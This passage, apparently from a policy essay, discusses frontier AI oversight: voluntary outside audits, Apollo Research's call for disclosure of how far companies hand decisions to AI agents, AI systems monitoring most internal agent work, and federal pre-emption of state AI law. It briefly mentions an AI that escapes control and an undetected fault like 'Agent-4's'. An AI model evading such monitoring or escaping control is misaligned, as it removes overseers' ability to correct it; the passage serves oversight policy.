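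Such reviews also depend on companies inviting them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the agents they used in-house, but a company with something to hide could have declined. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that investors, insurers and governments need reliable ways to verify that safeguards exist. That is a reason to make outside checks routine instead of leaving the timing to each company.

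### Apollo's call for visibility

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, published on 23 November 2026, Apollo Research asks policymakers to set a minimum standard for what companies disclose. Apollo uses "handoff" to mean the process by which people pass significant decisions to AI systems. It says AI agents write more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. It also says people review less than 0.01% of what internal agents do, while other AI systems monitor most of the rest. According to Apollo, the leading companies expect to complete the handoff in 2027 or 2028.

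The paper's main criticism is that each company chooses when to report how much work it has handed over to AI, and how to measure it. Google DeepMind, for example, reported that 88% of code changes still needed a person's help. That figure and Anthropic's 90% could both be true of the same company, even though they seem to describe opposite situations, because an engineer can steer a change that an AI writes from start to finish. An official comparing the two figures would learn almost nothing about which company had handed over more.

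Apollo would begin with reviewing and decision-making, the jobs that keep people in control of AI research, rather than with writing code. This seems the right order, because a company can still notice a fault like Agent-4's if AI writes all the code and people check the important parts, but it may not if AI also does the checking. Apollo has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells Watcher, a program that monitors AI agents.

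Apollo argues that governments can't use emergency powers, prepare for an AI that escapes control or slow down development unless they know how far the handoff has gone. Much of the discussion in Washington, however, was still about testing models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework centered on requiring the government to evaluate each model before release. The evaluators couldn't block a model, and a developer could release it if the evaluators missed their deadline. The framework wouldn't require an evaluation of models that stayed inside the company.

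Federal law could also weaken the state rules. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, discusses a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, which would override significant parts of state AI law. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, also complained that the framework Anthropic wrote to comply with the new laws contained nothing binding on internal deployment. Amodei replied that the framework needed to be flexible and that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one California passed.
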